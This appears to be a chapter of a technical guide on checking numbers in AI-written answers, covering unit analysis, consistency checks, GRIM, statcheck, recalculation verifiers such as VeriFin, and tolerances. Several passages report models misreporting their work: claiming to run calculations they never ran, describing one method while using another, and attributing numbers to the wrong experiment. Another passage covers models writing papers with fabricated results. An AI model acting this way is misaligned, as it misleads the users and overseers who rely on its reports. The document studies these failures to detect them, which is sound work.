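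## What can be checked from the answer alone?

A verifier can reject some wrong numbers without outside evidence because they contradict the rest of the answer or are impossible. These checks are worth running first because ordinary code can do most of them and they work even when a search finds nothing. However, a number that passes them all may still be wrong.

### Checking the units

Dimensional analysis tests whether a calculation produces the right kind of quantity. Physical units are combinations of a few base units, such as the kilogram, metre, second and ampere. The checker rewrites each unit in base units, combines them as the formula combines the numbers, and compares the result with the unit in the answer.

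The battery answer gets its 150 Ah by dividing 60 kWh by 400 V:

| Quantity | Unit in the answer | Base units |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | kilowatt-hour | kg·m²·s⁻² |
| Voltage | volt | kg·m²·s⁻³·A⁻¹ |
| Charge | ampere-hour | A·s |

Dividing the first row by the second gives

(kg·m²·s⁻²) ÷ (kg·m²·s⁻³·A⁻¹) = A·s.

The kilograms and metres cancel, which leaves current multiplied by time. That is electric charge, so the ampere-hour is a suitable unit. If the model had multiplied the energy by the voltage, the result would have been in kg²·m⁴·s⁻⁵·A⁻¹, and the check would have failed.

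Checking the dimensions doesn't show whether the number is right. A model that dropped the "kilo" from 60 kWh would divide 60 by 400 and get 0.15 Ah, which still has the dimensions of charge. The checker therefore has to convert the numbers too. 60 kWh is 216 million joules, and dividing by 400 V gives 540,000 ampere-seconds. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so this is 150 Ah.

Software can check both arithmetic and units. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) describes a verifier that reruns each step of a model's reasoning and uses Pint, a Python library for units, to test whether the units match. The values must agree to within a relative error of 10⁻⁵, which allows only for the small inaccuracies of computer arithmetic. According to the paper, this rules out faulty arithmetic and mismatched units in the steps covered, but doesn't guarantee that the science is correct.

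Some checks with similar names are much weaker. In *Physics-R1* (2026), a model trained on physics problems earns a "dimensional" reward if its solution contains at least one unit and a program recognises all the units in it, so a solution that gave the battery's charge as 150 kg would qualify. *Multi-Agent Verification* (2025) prompts a language model to check whether each step handles its units correctly. The model can cope with untidy notation, but its verdict may not follow from the units.

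A checker also needs the dimensions of each quantity, which are harder to determine when an answer describes a formula in words. *AI Buckingham* (2026), a system for finding scaling laws in physics, uses a language model to identify the quantities and assign each one its powers of the base units. GPT-5 mini then checks these assignments against stored records of physical quantities and can trigger one revision.

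### Errors that leave the units unchanged

The faulty figure in the battery answer passes a dimensional check. Multiplying by 1.1 and dividing by 0.9 both give an energy, because neither number has a unit. For the same reason, dimensional analysis can't distinguish the correct formula for kinetic energy, ½mv², from mv². It also misses a constant with the right unit and the wrong value, such as 8.9 m/s² for the acceleration due to gravity instead of 9.8.

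Different quantities can have the same dimensions. Torque, the turning effect of a force, is measured in newton-metres and energy in joules, but both units are kg·m²·s⁻² in base units. A program that treats joules as interchangeable with kg·m²·s⁻², as the verifier in *Neuro-symbolic PRM* does, will accept a torque where the formula needs an energy. In the battery answer, the energy drawn from the grid, the energy stored and the energy lost as heat are all in kilowatt-hours, and only the "quantity measured" field of the claim record distinguishes them.

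### Checking the numbers against each other

Arithmetic is better at finding the mistake. The battery gains 42 kWh, and the answer says that the charge draws 46.2 kWh from the grid. The share that reaches the battery is therefore

42 ÷ 46.2 = 90.9%,

which implies a loss of 9.1%. But the stated loss is 10%, so the answer contradicts itself. Rounding 46.2 to one decimal place can't explain the difference, since any value from 46.15 to 46.25 implies a loss between 9.0% and 9.2%.

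Working backwards makes the error easier to see. The grid energy is only 1% too low, but the implied loss is about 9% below the stated one, because the loss is a small difference between two much larger numbers. A checker that allowed a 1% error in the grid energy would miss the mistake there but could still catch it in the loss. Working backwards also magnifies the effect of rounding. If the model had correctly rounded the grid energy to 47 kWh, the implied loss would be 10.6%, and a checker that ignored the rounding might reject a correct answer.

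A contradiction doesn't show which number is wrong. These figures would also agree if the loss were 9.1% or the capacity were 59.4 kWh. The 46.2 is probably the wrong one here, because the loss came from the user's question and the capacity from a data sheet. A model asked to make its answer consistent, without information about where each number came from, might change the loss to 9.1% and leave the real error in place.

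Rates and durations allow a similar test. Drawing 46.2 kWh from the grid in 50 minutes takes about 55 kW, so the answer's figures are consistent only if the 50 kW is the power reaching the battery. The test can't show whether the user meant 50 kW in that sense.

In longer answers, the figures to check are usually parts that should add up to a total and percentages given with counts. The claim that 18 of 24 tests (80%) passed must contain an error, because 18 of 24 is 75%. Averages are also worth checking, since Anik and colleagues appear to have miscalculated their F1 score.

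Numbers can also become inconsistent during editing, when someone changes a figure in a table but forgets the sentence that quotes it. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a program that looks for such inconsistencies in scientific manuscripts. It uses a language model to compare the text with the tables and the abstract with the body, among other things. A language model helps because the program must first recognise that two passages refer to the same result. Code could then compare the numbers.

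### Impossible and implausible values

Some numbers are wrong regardless of the rest of the answer. No object has a negative mass, and no event has a probability above 1. A charger can't deliver more energy than it takes in, so the grid energy in the battery answer must be at least 42 kWh. If the model had multiplied by 0.9 instead of dividing, it would have got 37.8 kWh, which implies an efficiency of 111%. The figure it actually gave is wrong but still at least 42 kWh, so this check doesn't catch the error.

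A checker can apply a bound correctly only if they understand the quantity. A heat pump's efficiency may be given as 300% if it supplies three units of heat for each unit of electricity. This is possible because the pump moves heat from outside instead of generating it. Profit can also grow by 300%, but the share of customers who complain can't exceed 100%.

Conservation laws give tighter limits. In the battery example, the energy from the grid must equal the energy stored plus the heat. If 10% of the 46.2 kWh from the grid is lost as heat, 41.58 kWh is left for the battery, which is 0.42 kWh too little. *Physics-R1* penalizes answers that violate conservation in about 3,100 problems, but only if the answer is more than 5% from the value that balances the inputs and outputs, so it would miss an error as small as the one in the battery answer.

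*CMPhysBench* (2025), a test of language models on the physics of solids and liquids, recommends unit checks and conservation laws as safeguards while a model is generating its answer. It also recommends limit tests, which put extreme values into a formula. The model in the battery example in effect used

grid energy = stored energy × (1 + loss).

With a loss of 100%, this formula gives 84 kWh. But if all the energy from the grid became heat, no amount of it would charge the battery. The correct formula, stored energy ÷ (1 − loss), grows without limit as the loss approaches 100%. So a limit test finds an error that dimensional analysis can't, provided the answer shows its formula.

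An order-of-magnitude check looks for values that are possible but very unlikely, often because of a wrong prefix. Suppose an answer gives a phone battery's capacity as 4,000 Ah instead of 4,000 mAh. At 3.7 V, that is 14.8 kWh, about a quarter of the capacity of a typical electric car's battery. The check requires some outside knowledge, because the verifier needs a rough idea of how much energy a phone battery can hold. It is useful only for large errors, and because an unusual value can be correct, the verifier should examine it more closely instead of rejecting it automatically.

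### The GRIM test

Researchers who check published papers have developed more specialised tests that need only the reported numbers. *The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) introduced one called GRIM ("granularity-related inconsistency of means"), which checks whether a reported average is possible for whole-number data.

They illustrate it with an invented study in which people rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they believe that pigs can fly. The average rating of 28 people is supposedly 5.19. The sum of 28 whole numbers is a whole number, and 5.19 × 28 = 145.32, so the nearest possible sums are 145 and 146:

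145 ÷ 28 = 5.18

146 ÷ 28 = 5.21

No set of 28 whole-number ratings has an average that rounds to 5.19. The study's other group has 27 people, and its reported average of 3.86 is also impossible, because 104 ÷ 27 rounds to 3.85 and 105 ÷ 27 rounds to 3.89.

If each person answers several questions and the researchers average the results, the possible means are closer together. With N people and L questions, the gap between possible means is

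1 ÷ (N × L).

For means reported to two decimal places, the test therefore works only if N × L is below 100. Even then, some wrong means pass by chance. A random mean has about a 28% chance of passing for a group of 28, and a 75% chance for a group of 75. Checking several means from one study works better, since six random means for groups of 75 would all pass only 18% of the time.

Brown and Heathers examined 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals and could apply the test to 71 of them. Thirty-six contained at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received enough information to check nine. All nine had at least one real reporting error, and three needed extensive corrections. The causes were often simple mistakes, such as a spreadsheet formula that included the wrong cells or a sample size that still counted excluded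 participants. In one article, however, some of the apparent errors arose because Brown and Heathers had mistaken an average of several questions for a single question.

The GRIM test also works on percentages. With one decimal place, it can find impossible values for samples of up to about 1,000, which makes it suitable for benchmark scores. GPT-5.4 Pro's score on negated numbers, 39.2% of 52 claims, fails the test because 20 of 52 is 38.5% and 21 of 52 is 40.4%. The explanation seems to be a harmless error in the denominator, since leaving out one unreadable response gives 20 of 51, or 39.2%.

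It has nothing to offer on the battery answer, because energy and mass don't come in whole numbers.

### Statcheck and its false alarms

Statcheck is a program that recalculates p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. They often report the p-value with the test statistic and the degrees of freedom (a number related to the sample size). Statcheck can recalculate the p-value from these without the data.

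*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) describes statcheck, which converts an article to plain text and searches for results in exact American Psychological Association (APA) style, such as "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". It then recalculates the p-value and compares it with the reported one. A mismatch is an inconsistency, or a gross inconsistency if it changes whether the result is significant.

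Statcheck allows for rounding. A reported t value of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives p = .055, which seems to contradict "p < .05". But 2.0 could have been rounded from 2.05, for which p is .0498, so it accepts the result.

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals and extracted 258,105 results. About 9.7% of the p-values were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent. Because most articles report many results, 49.6% of the articles with extracted results had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% had a gross one. As with the battery answer, the check doesn't show which number is wrong. If someone types "F(2,56) = 1.203" instead of "12.03", statcheck flags the result even though the p-value is correct.

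Researchers dispute how many of these flags are false alarms. When Nuijten and colleagues compared statcheck with an earlier manual check of 49 articles, statcheck read 67.5% of the results and marked 7.2% of those as inconsistent, while the manual check had found 4.3%. Much of the gap came from p-values reported as ".000", which statcheck counts as errors because a p-value can't be exactly zero. Another 11 cases were p-values that researchers had deliberately raised because they had run several tests, a standard correction that statcheck ignores. Nuijten and colleagues consider such corrections rare because only 0.3% of their articles contained the word "Bonferroni", the best-known correction. But that search would miss other corrections and any articles that described a correction without naming it.

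The dispute became heated when statcheck's results for individual papers appeared on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. In October 2016, the German Psychological Society demanded the removal of all incorrect comments. According to *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), published the next month, even demonstrably wrong comments were still on the site.

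Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested the program on 187 short strings. Of these, 52 differed only in the letter naming the statistic, such as "A(12)=.3, p<.05". Statcheck read 46 of the 52 and treated 43 as chi-square tests, though none named that test. It also missed results with a semicolon where APA style has a comma, and skipped one with an impossible p-value of 3.45. Böschen, who developed a rival extraction tool, chose the strings to expose weaknesses, so they don't show how often the program fails on real articles. Removing some of the misread statistics from the large psychology sample lowers its estimated error rate only slightly. The criticism that statcheck misses many results has stronger support, since its own developers found that it overlooked about a third.

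Different tests catch different errors. The invented study of flying pigs reports "t(53) = 3.59, p < .001" for the difference between the two groups. Statcheck would find no error in this result, and the t value agrees with the reported means and standard deviations, but only GRIM shows that the means are impossible.

### Using these tools on text written by models

No published study seems to have tested GRIM or statcheck on technical answers written by language models. Both should work in principle, because the arithmetic is the same whoever wrote the text. A developer could instruct a model to report its results in the style statcheck reads.

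A language model could instead extract the inputs, which would avoid the dependence on one style. For *Kurate*, a system for assessing the quality of medical studies, Vowels and Cummins (2026) compared their models' extractions from published trial results with expert labels. The extracted p-values matched in 21 of 22 cases, but confidence intervals matched in only 19 of 30 and percentages in 10 of 16. Some of the mismatches reflect ambiguity in the test, since most of the numerical passages contained more than one number. Even so, GRIM needs the correct percentage and sample size, so an extraction error could easily make a correct figure look impossible.

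Arithmetic patterns can also help identify papers that a model has invented. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 write computer-science papers with made-up results, then compared the tables in these papers with those in papers by people. Neighbouring numbers in the human tables were more often related as differences or percentage changes. A detector combined this pattern with other features, mainly how unusual the digits were for a table with those headings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.987 on papers by GPT-4o and 0.883 on papers by GPT-5.2, which it had not seen in training. Such a detector may help an editor decide which papers to investigate, but it can't show that any particular number is wrong.

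### Consistent but wrong

None of these checks can detect a wrong operand that the model has used correctly throughout. Suppose the data sheet gives the pack's capacity as 58 kWh, but the model remembers it as 60 kWh and makes no other mistake:

| | Answer based on 60 kWh | Answer based on 58 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | 150 Ah | 145 Ah |
| Charging time | 50.4 minutes | 48.7 minutes |
| Energy from the grid | 46.7 kWh | 45.1 kWh |
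| Mass of the cells | 240 kg | 232 kg |

Both columns have the right units and plausible values, and the numbers within each column are consistent. Only the data sheet can show that the first column is wrong. The consistency might even mislead a reader, who could take four matching figures as four pieces of evidence when they all depend on the same mistaken capacity.

Such errors may be more common than bad arithmetic. Guan and colleagues attributed only two of the wrong financial answers they classified to faulty arithmetic. Consistency checks might catch more than those two, because a wrong formula can also produce a contradiction, as it does in the battery answer. *OmniScientist* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an AI system that carries out research. Over 36 runs, two thirds of the rejections by the system's built-in checks concerned which results it chose to present rather than arithmetic.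 Typically, the draft treated a non-significant result as a finding.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 256 numerical claims in 18 papers by AI research agents back to the files the agents had produced. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in those files, but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A real accuracy score from the wrong run will usually have the right units, lie between 0% and 100%, and be possible for the sample size. Searching the files for the number is also a poor test, since it accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed values. The checker has to establish which run produced the number, and can't do that from the paper alone.

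## How can a calculated number be checked by redoing the calculation?

To check whether a calculated value comes from the right inputs and the right formula, a verifier has to redo the calculation with inputs and a formula obtained outside the answer, because unit and consistency checks can't show this. It finds a source for each operand and for the formula, runs the calculation (usually in code), and compares the result with the stated value.

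To recalculate the grid energy in the battery answer, a checker takes the 60 kWh capacity from the pack's data sheet, and the charge levels and 10% loss from the user's question. Because the loss is a share of the grid energy, the grid energy equals the stored energy divided by (1 − loss). The stored energy is 42 kWh, so the grid energy is 42 ÷ 0.9 = 46.7 kWh, and the answer's figure of 46.2 kWh is wrong.

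### Why the formula can't come from the answer

Technical answers often show their working, which can be tested for slips in arithmetic. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a judge for this purpose. It prompts a language model to pick out the equations in a solution, turn them into Python and test whether the two sides agree to within a small tolerance, such as 0.01. It leaves out approximate equations. The battery answer contains no slips in arithmetic, and this judge would accept 42 × 1.1 = 46.2 because the multiplication is correct.

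*When Tools Lie* (2026), a test of AI agents whose tools return wrong results, distinguishes repeating a calculation from checking it by another method. One agent's tool gave 88/5 as the value of 2x² − 2 at x = 3. The agent repeated the substitution and got 16. Another agent's tool gave only the root 8 for x² − 11x + 24 = 0. That agent factorised the expression and found the missing root, 3. Repeating the calculation was enough in the first case because the formula was right and only the tool's result was wrong. It would not help with the battery answer, which uses the wrong formula.

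A separately written check can still share the original mistake. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied this with finite element analysis, which calculates how a structure deforms by dividing it into many small pieces. They had AI agents write, test and submit programs for 17 tasks, then examined 249 runs in which the submitted program was wrong. In 71 of these (28.5%), the agent's own tests contained the same error as the program. More often, the tests covered too little (73.1%) or relied on generic consistency checks (70.3%), which a wrong program may pass. Language models assigned these categories. The analysis also left out successful runs, so it can't show how often agents with the same testing habits submitted correct programs.

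Hamdi and colleagues then had one agent write the program and another write the tests. They estimate that three attempts at a task would all succeed 88.8% of the time with two agents, compared with at most 78.8% when a single agent did both jobs. This suggests that a separate tester helps, but they call the comparison exploratory, and it covers only five attempts at each task.

A recalculation can be more or less independent of the original. *Integrating Slides, Mathematics, and Simulation in One Page* (2026), which describes interactive teaching pages for engineering courses, reports three checks of the pages' reference values. The developer compared the values with known solutions where these existed, and recalculated them in Python. A colleague then ran the third check in MATLAB without seeing the values on the pages. The paper also discloses that the developer had prepared the MATLAB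 files and that two quantities were calculated with the same numerical method as before. A misunderstanding on the developer's part could therefore have gone undetected in all three checks.

Asking a model to criticise its own work is an even less independent check. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) instead uses a program to compare the equations in a model-written simulation with the intended ones and list any missing or extra terms. This comparison doesn't rely on the model noticing its own mistakes, but someone still has to supply the right equations.

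### How one wrong operand spreads

Take again the case in which the data sheet gives the battery's capacity as 58 kWh and the answer uses 60 kWh. A verifier can find out where each error began by calculating every value twice, once with the answer's operands and once with those from the sources. It uses the independent formula both times:

| Claim | In the answer | With the answer's operands | With the source's operands | Cause of the difference |
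|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 kWh | not calculated | 58 kWh | wrong operand |
| Charge | 150 Ah | 150 Ah | 145 Ah | wrong capacity |
| Charging time | about 50 minutes | 50.4 minutes | 48.7 minutes | wrong capacity, probably harmless |
| Grid energy | 46.2 kWh | 46.7 kWh | 45.1 kWh | wrong capacity and wrong formula |
| Mass of the cells | about 240 kg | 240 kg | 232 kg | wrong capacity |

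The answer contains two mistakes, the capacity and the loss formula. Counting every affected value as a separate mistake would make the answer look much worse. But a reader might order equipment based on one of those values, so the verifier should reject each value that is outside the tolerance and record the capacity error once as their common cause.

Calculating both ways also reveals mistakes that cancel out. The wrong formula makes the grid energy 1% too low, while the wrong capacity makes it 3.4% too high. If the data sheet had said 59.4 kWh, the two mistakes would have cancelled exactly:

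0.7 × 59.4 ÷ 0.9 = 46.2 kWh.

A verifier that compared only the final value would have accepted the answer. Recalculating from the answer's own operands gives 46.7 kWh, not 46.2, and that mismatch would still show that the formula is wrong.

An error in an operand can shrink or grow as it passes through a formula. For a small relative error in an operand x, the relative error in the result y is roughly

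(x ÷ y) × (dy/dx) × relative error in x.

The multiplier for the capacity is 1, so a capacity that is 3% too high makes the grid energy 3% too high. The multiplier for the loss is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11. If the true loss were 12% instead of 10%, the correct grid energy would be 47.7 kWh, only 2.3% more than before. A verifier that tested only the result, with a 5% tolerance, would miss this substantial error in the loss, so a verifier also has to compare each operand with its source.

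### How VeriFin finds the operands and the formula

VeriFin, Hall and colleagues' verifier for company accounts, follows the whole procedure. It relies on XBRL, a format in which companies attach machine-readable labels to the figures in their filings. A language model reads the question and the evidence and, without using the answer being checked, proposes a plan that names the operands, period, unit and formula. VeriFin then tests this plan against the filing.

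Each operand must match a filed figure by concept (an official label such as AccountsPayableCurrent), period and unit. To identify the concept, VeriFin first checks the company's filed calculation rules, which list the items that make up each total. If these don't identify it, VeriFin checks a registry of 126 financial concepts. If neither does, it compares the words in the table row with those in the official labels. A matching label must contain every word in the row, and if several do, VeriFin chooses the one with the fewest extra words.

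The period has to match because a filing usually reports the same concept for several years, and the unit has to match because tables may be in thousands or millions of dollars. VeriFin then takes the value from the filed record, even if the language model read a different number in the text. If VeriFin can't match every operand, it abstains.

For the formula, VeriFin gives priority to any operation stated in the question, followed by the company's calculation rules, the registry's definitions of financial measures, and finally a definition in the text of the filing. A calculation rule has the form

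f(x₁, …, xₙ) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each weight w is +1 or −1. Apple's gross profit for 2025, for example, is revenue minus the cost of goods sold, so the weights are +1 and −1 and the result is 416,161 − 220,960 = $195,201 million. VeriFin abstains if none of these sources gives a complete and unambiguous formula.

It then passes the operands, the formula and the answer to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of mathematical constraints can all hold at once. With mᵢ for the filed value of operand i, v for the recalculated value, c for the value in the answer and τ for the tolerance, the constraints are

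xᵢ = mᵢ for every operand, v = f(x₁, …, xₙ), and |v − c| ≤ τ.

The tolerance is half a unit in the last reported digit. For Apple's total operating expenses, in millions of dollars, the constraints become

x₁ = 34,550, x₂ = 27,601, v = x₁ + x₂, and |v − c| ≤ 0.5.

An answer of 62,151 satisfies all the constraints, so VeriFin returns "Verified". An answer of 57,467, the previous year's total, can't satisfy the last constraint, so VeriFin returns "Violated". It returns "Abstain" if an operand or the formula is missing, or if Z3 can't determine whether the constraints can be satisfied.

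When every operand is fixed, ordinary code could add the numbers and compare the totals as well as Z3 does. Z3's main advantage is that it can identify which constraints conflict, and Hall and colleagues used this to help models correct their answers. On the 600-question set, Qwen3-30B corrected 46.3% of its rejected answers on the first try with this feedback, and 6.5% after a general request to try again. The two conditions used different sets of rejected answers, so the gap is only a rough indication of the feedback's effect. The feedback also identifies the filed values and the relation between them, so the model has little left to work out.

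### How well VeriFin performs

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six models to questions from three sets. XBRLFiling is the set of 600 that they built themselves. FinanceBench and TAT-DQA are existing sets, from which they took 67 and 403 questions. VeriFin accepted no answer that was known to be wrong in any of the 18 combinations. The next table compares it with an LLM judge on five of them. Except in the first row, the judge's correct acceptances follow by arithmetic from its published precision and accuracy:

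| Answers from | Question set | VeriFin: correct accepted | VeriFin: correct rejected | VeriFin: abstained | Judge: correct accepted | Judge: wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | XBRLFiling | 304 | 63 | 2 | 166 | 87 |
| Qwen3-30B | TAT-DQA | 196 | 73 | 82 | about 270 | 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | XBRLFiling | 560 | 37 | 0 | 554 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | TAT-DQA | 282 | 28 | 80 | about 370 | 31 |
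| GPT-5.5 | FinanceBench | 34 | 6 | 20 | 57 | 9 |

Hall and colleagues emphasise the result in the first row, which is the most favourable of the five because the questions come from the same filed rules that VeriFin consults. The advantage also almost disappears with a stronger answering model. GPT-5.5 got only three of the 600 questions wrong, and the judge accepted one of those three answers.

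On TAT-DQA, where VeriFin often had to find its formula elsewhere, it abstained on about a fifth of GPT-5.5's answers. The judge accepted roughly 400 of the 403 answers, including about 90 more correct ones than VeriFin, but also 31 wrong ones. Because it rejected almost nothing, its precision of 92.3% mostly reflects how often GPT-5.5 was right. VeriFin is preferable if a wrong figure is worse than having to look up about 110 answers by hand.

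FinanceBench is a weak test of how VeriFin would handle unfamiliar measures, because Hall and colleagues made 19 of the 59 financial measure entries in VeriFin's registry specifically for it. Even so, VeriFin abstained on 20 of GPT-5.5's 67 answers. Some of the perfect precision scores are also based on very few answers. With Qwen2.5-7B on FinanceBench, VeriFin accepted only ten, so the 95% confidence interval for its precision runs from 69.2% to 100%.

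Most of the false rejects that Hall and colleagues describe came from errors made before the arithmetic. VeriFin sometimes used the wrong period, mixed up sign conventions or misidentified a quantity. In one case, it treated the net value of a company's property and equipment as the gross value and adjusted it for depreciation a second time. Such errors can make VeriFin reject a correct answer instead of abstaining. The abstentions weren't caused by arithmetic errors either. They occurred when VeriFin couldn't establish a formula, connect the evidence to the question or find a usable number in the answer.

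### Calculations graded by execution in environmental science

Atmospheric science textbooks contain many established formulas. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a test called AtmosCoder-Bench from 436 problems in 13 textbooks. The problems require 734 values in all, and a model must get every value in a problem right to pass it.

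To create each reference value, one model wrote a program from the problem's text alone. Models from two other developers then had to reach the same result independently. Ran and colleagues compared the results with the textbook's printed answer where there was one, and an expert reworked every calculation.

Models answered in one of two ways. In code mode, a model wrote a Python function that took the given values as inputs and returned each answer with its unit. The grader ran this function and ignored everything the model had written about it. In direct mode, the model worked through the problem in prose and gave its final values and units. A model had up to five attempts if its code didn't run or an answer was missing, but it couldn't revise a wrong answer.

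Before comparing values, the grader used a fixed table to convert them to common units, including compound units and temperatures in Celsius or kelvin. It accepted a relative error of up to 5%.

In code mode, scores ranged from 41.1% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 97.6% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning on. Running code made surprisingly little difference to accuracy. Across the six configurations that Ran and colleagues tested in both modes, code mode scored between 1.4 points lower and 3.0 points higher than direct mode. Running code makes the arithmetic reliable, but it doesn't correct a wrong formula.

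One problem is to find how high a layer of moist air must rise before fog forms. In direct mode, GPT-5.5 without reasoning and both versions of Qwen-3.6-27B divided the gap between the air temperature and the dew point, 6.08 °C, by the rate at which rising air cools, 9.8 °C per kilometre. This gives 0.62 km, but the reference answer is 0.76 km. The units and the division are correct, but the dew point also falls as air rises, by roughly 2 °C per kilometre, so the gap closes more slowly. When GPT-5.5 wrote code, it solved for the point of saturation directly and passed all three runs. Qwen-3.6-27B without reasoning sometimes used the wrong formula in its code too.

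Models also described one calculation and performed another. In a problem about water vapour near a cloud droplet, models wrote the correct law, with a minus sign showing that vapour flows from moist air to dry, and then reported a positive number. Four of the six configurations did this in all three direct runs. The reported number had the right sign in 6 of 18 direct runs and 14 of 18 code runs. A verifier that read only the formula would have missed the error, which is a good reason to run the calculation the answer actually performs and compare the result with an independent value.

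Ran and colleagues also searched for cases where a model claimed to have run a calculation that it never ran. They confirmed ten, eight from two specialised climate models and two from Qwen-3.6-27B. They found none from the strongest models, but they searched for particular wording, so they would have missed less explicit cases.

### When a familiar formula no longer applies

Ran and colleagues tested whether models adapt their formulas to the problem by changing one condition in each of 67 problems so that the usual method gave a wrong answer. One original problem gives the heat flow at the ground and asks for the typical speed of rising air. The altered version gives the average heat flow through the whole layer of air, which is half the value at the ground. The formula needs the ground value, so the average must be doubled first, which leads to an answer of 3.53 m/s. In 6 of 27 runs, models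 put the average directly into the formula and returned 2.80 m/s. The input had the right number and unit but was the wrong quantity for the formula, and at least one model had correctly labelled it as an average in its own code.

After solving an original problem, the two strongest configurations failed the altered version 3% of the time, and the weakest failed it 36% of the time. The hardest changes pushed a standard approximation outside the range where it works, and models solved only 42% of the resulting problems. GPT-5.5 proposed most of the altered problems, and Ran and colleagues kept only those that a strong model could solve, so the test probably understates how often the strongest models fail.

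The study also shows that it is risky to treat agreement between models as independent confirmation. On a problem about the effect of the Earth's rotation on gravity, 27 of 48 runs gave 0.345%, exactly half the correct value, and only eight were right. A majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer. Ran and colleagues had to use agreement between models to set some of their reference values, although an expert then reworked each one.

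Published reference values can be wrong too. Ran and colleagues audited another atmospheric-science test and judged 19 of its 67 question templates defective. Their audit initially flagged 21, but two of those had correct answers in a different unit.

### Other verifiers that run code

Feng, An and colleagues (2025) built *CoSineVerifier*, a small language model that can call a Python interpreter and a unit converter. It decides whether a scientific answer matches a reference answer when the two look different, for example because one is a formula and the other a number. On SCI-Bench, a test for verifiers with 2,500 items, it was right 89.7% of the time, compared with 87.5% for OpenAI's o3, a much larger model without these tools. Access to the tools wasn't enough by itself, since about 77% of its tool-assisted verdicts were right after the first stage of training. Further training raised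 this to 90%.

However, CoSineVerifier needs a reference answer. It could confirm that 42 ÷ 0.9 equals 46.7 to one decimal place, but someone would have to supply 42 ÷ 0.9 as the right calculation. It handles the last two steps of the procedure but does not identify the operands or the formula.

Checking an engineering simulation takes more than comparing final values, because a program can run without crashing on the wrong inputs. In *OceanCoder* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote a program to simulate lowering a 65-tonne load to the seabed, but it changed the specified properties of the lifting lines. The simulation ran to the end, but its time for first contact with the seabed was wrong by 0.93 seconds, and the task allowed an error of only 0.01 seconds.

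Their verifier checks the inputs against the task, confirms that the simulation ran the required analyses, and then checks the results. It accepts a program only if all three checks pass. The first check can catch the altered lifting lines directly by comparing their properties with the task, much as VeriFin matches each operand to a figure in a filing.

Calculations in building design can be checked against an outside authority, the building code. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a system that first tests its calculation software on standard cases, such as simple beams with known solutions. It then checks that the model of the structure has supports and loads, shows the user a drawing to confirm, and compares the results with the limits in the code. The user needs to confirm the drawing because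 the software could correctly calculate the stresses in a different beam from the one intended.

### When no source settles the formula

Many technical calculations have several defensible formulas. Ran and colleagues excluded problems with more than one valid answer but missed a few. One problem specifies a standard set of charts for calculating how smoke spreads on an overcast night. Only 2 of 48 runs passed. GPT-5.5 with reasoning incorrectly reported using those charts when it had used a different published approximation. But the reference value itself came from one of several formulas that researchers have fitted to the charts, so Ran and colleagues didn't count the failures as evidence about the limits of the models' abilities.

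A verifier can handle some of these cases by calculating the value under each reasonable formula. If all the results agree within the tolerance, the choice of formula doesn't matter. The battery answer's charging time is 50 or 56 minutes depending on where the 50 kW is measured, and these results differ by more than the tolerance. The verifier should then report both assumptions or abstain, because if it chooses one, it could give a confident verdict on a different question from the one the user asked.

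A formula can also be tested without an authoritative source. *FEM-Bench* (2025) lists several checks for structural calculations, in which engineers test whether the forces balance, whether a symmetrical structure gives symmetrical results, and whether the answer approaches a fixed value as they divide the structure more finely. These checks are useful but not sufficient. Hamdi and colleagues found that agents that submitted wrong programs had often relied on generic consistency checks.

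*Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) describes stricter checks that its authors applied to an AI system's mathematical work. They tried each new method on a solved problem before applying it to an open one, and found a faulty library routine and a sign error. They also ran versions of the calculation that should fail, to make sure the real one wasn't succeeding for some unrelated reason. Where possible, they calculated a quantity by two independent methods.

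A known case can expose the mistake in the battery answer, but only if it tests the part in doubt. With no loss, the right and wrong formulas both give 42 kWh. With a loss of 50%, the grid must supply twice the stored energy, or 84 kWh, while the model's method gives 42 × 1.5 = 63 kWh. No such simple case exists for how charging slows as a particular battery fills. A formula for that is fitted to measurements, and only measurements of the same car and charger can show whether it is close enough.

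## How close must a number be to count as correct?

Even with a trustworthy reference value, whether a number counts as correct can depend on the tolerance, as it does for the battery answer's grid energy, which is only 1% below the correct value.

### Tolerance formulas

In these formulas, x is the stated value and g is the reference value. An absolute tolerance a is a fixed amount in the unit of the claim:

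|x − g| ≤ a.

A fixed tolerance suits quantities whose uncertainty doesn't depend on their size, such as readings from a thermometer that is accurate to 0.5 °C. It works badly when the quantities being checked differ greatly in size. A tolerance of 0.5 kWh is fairly strict for a car battery, but almost any figure for a phone battery, which holds about 0.015 kWh, would fall within it.

A relative tolerance b grows with the reference value:

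|x − g| ≤ b|g|.

A verifier can also take the tolerance from the way the answer writes the number. If x has d decimal places, half a unit in its last reported place is

h = ½ × 10^(−d),

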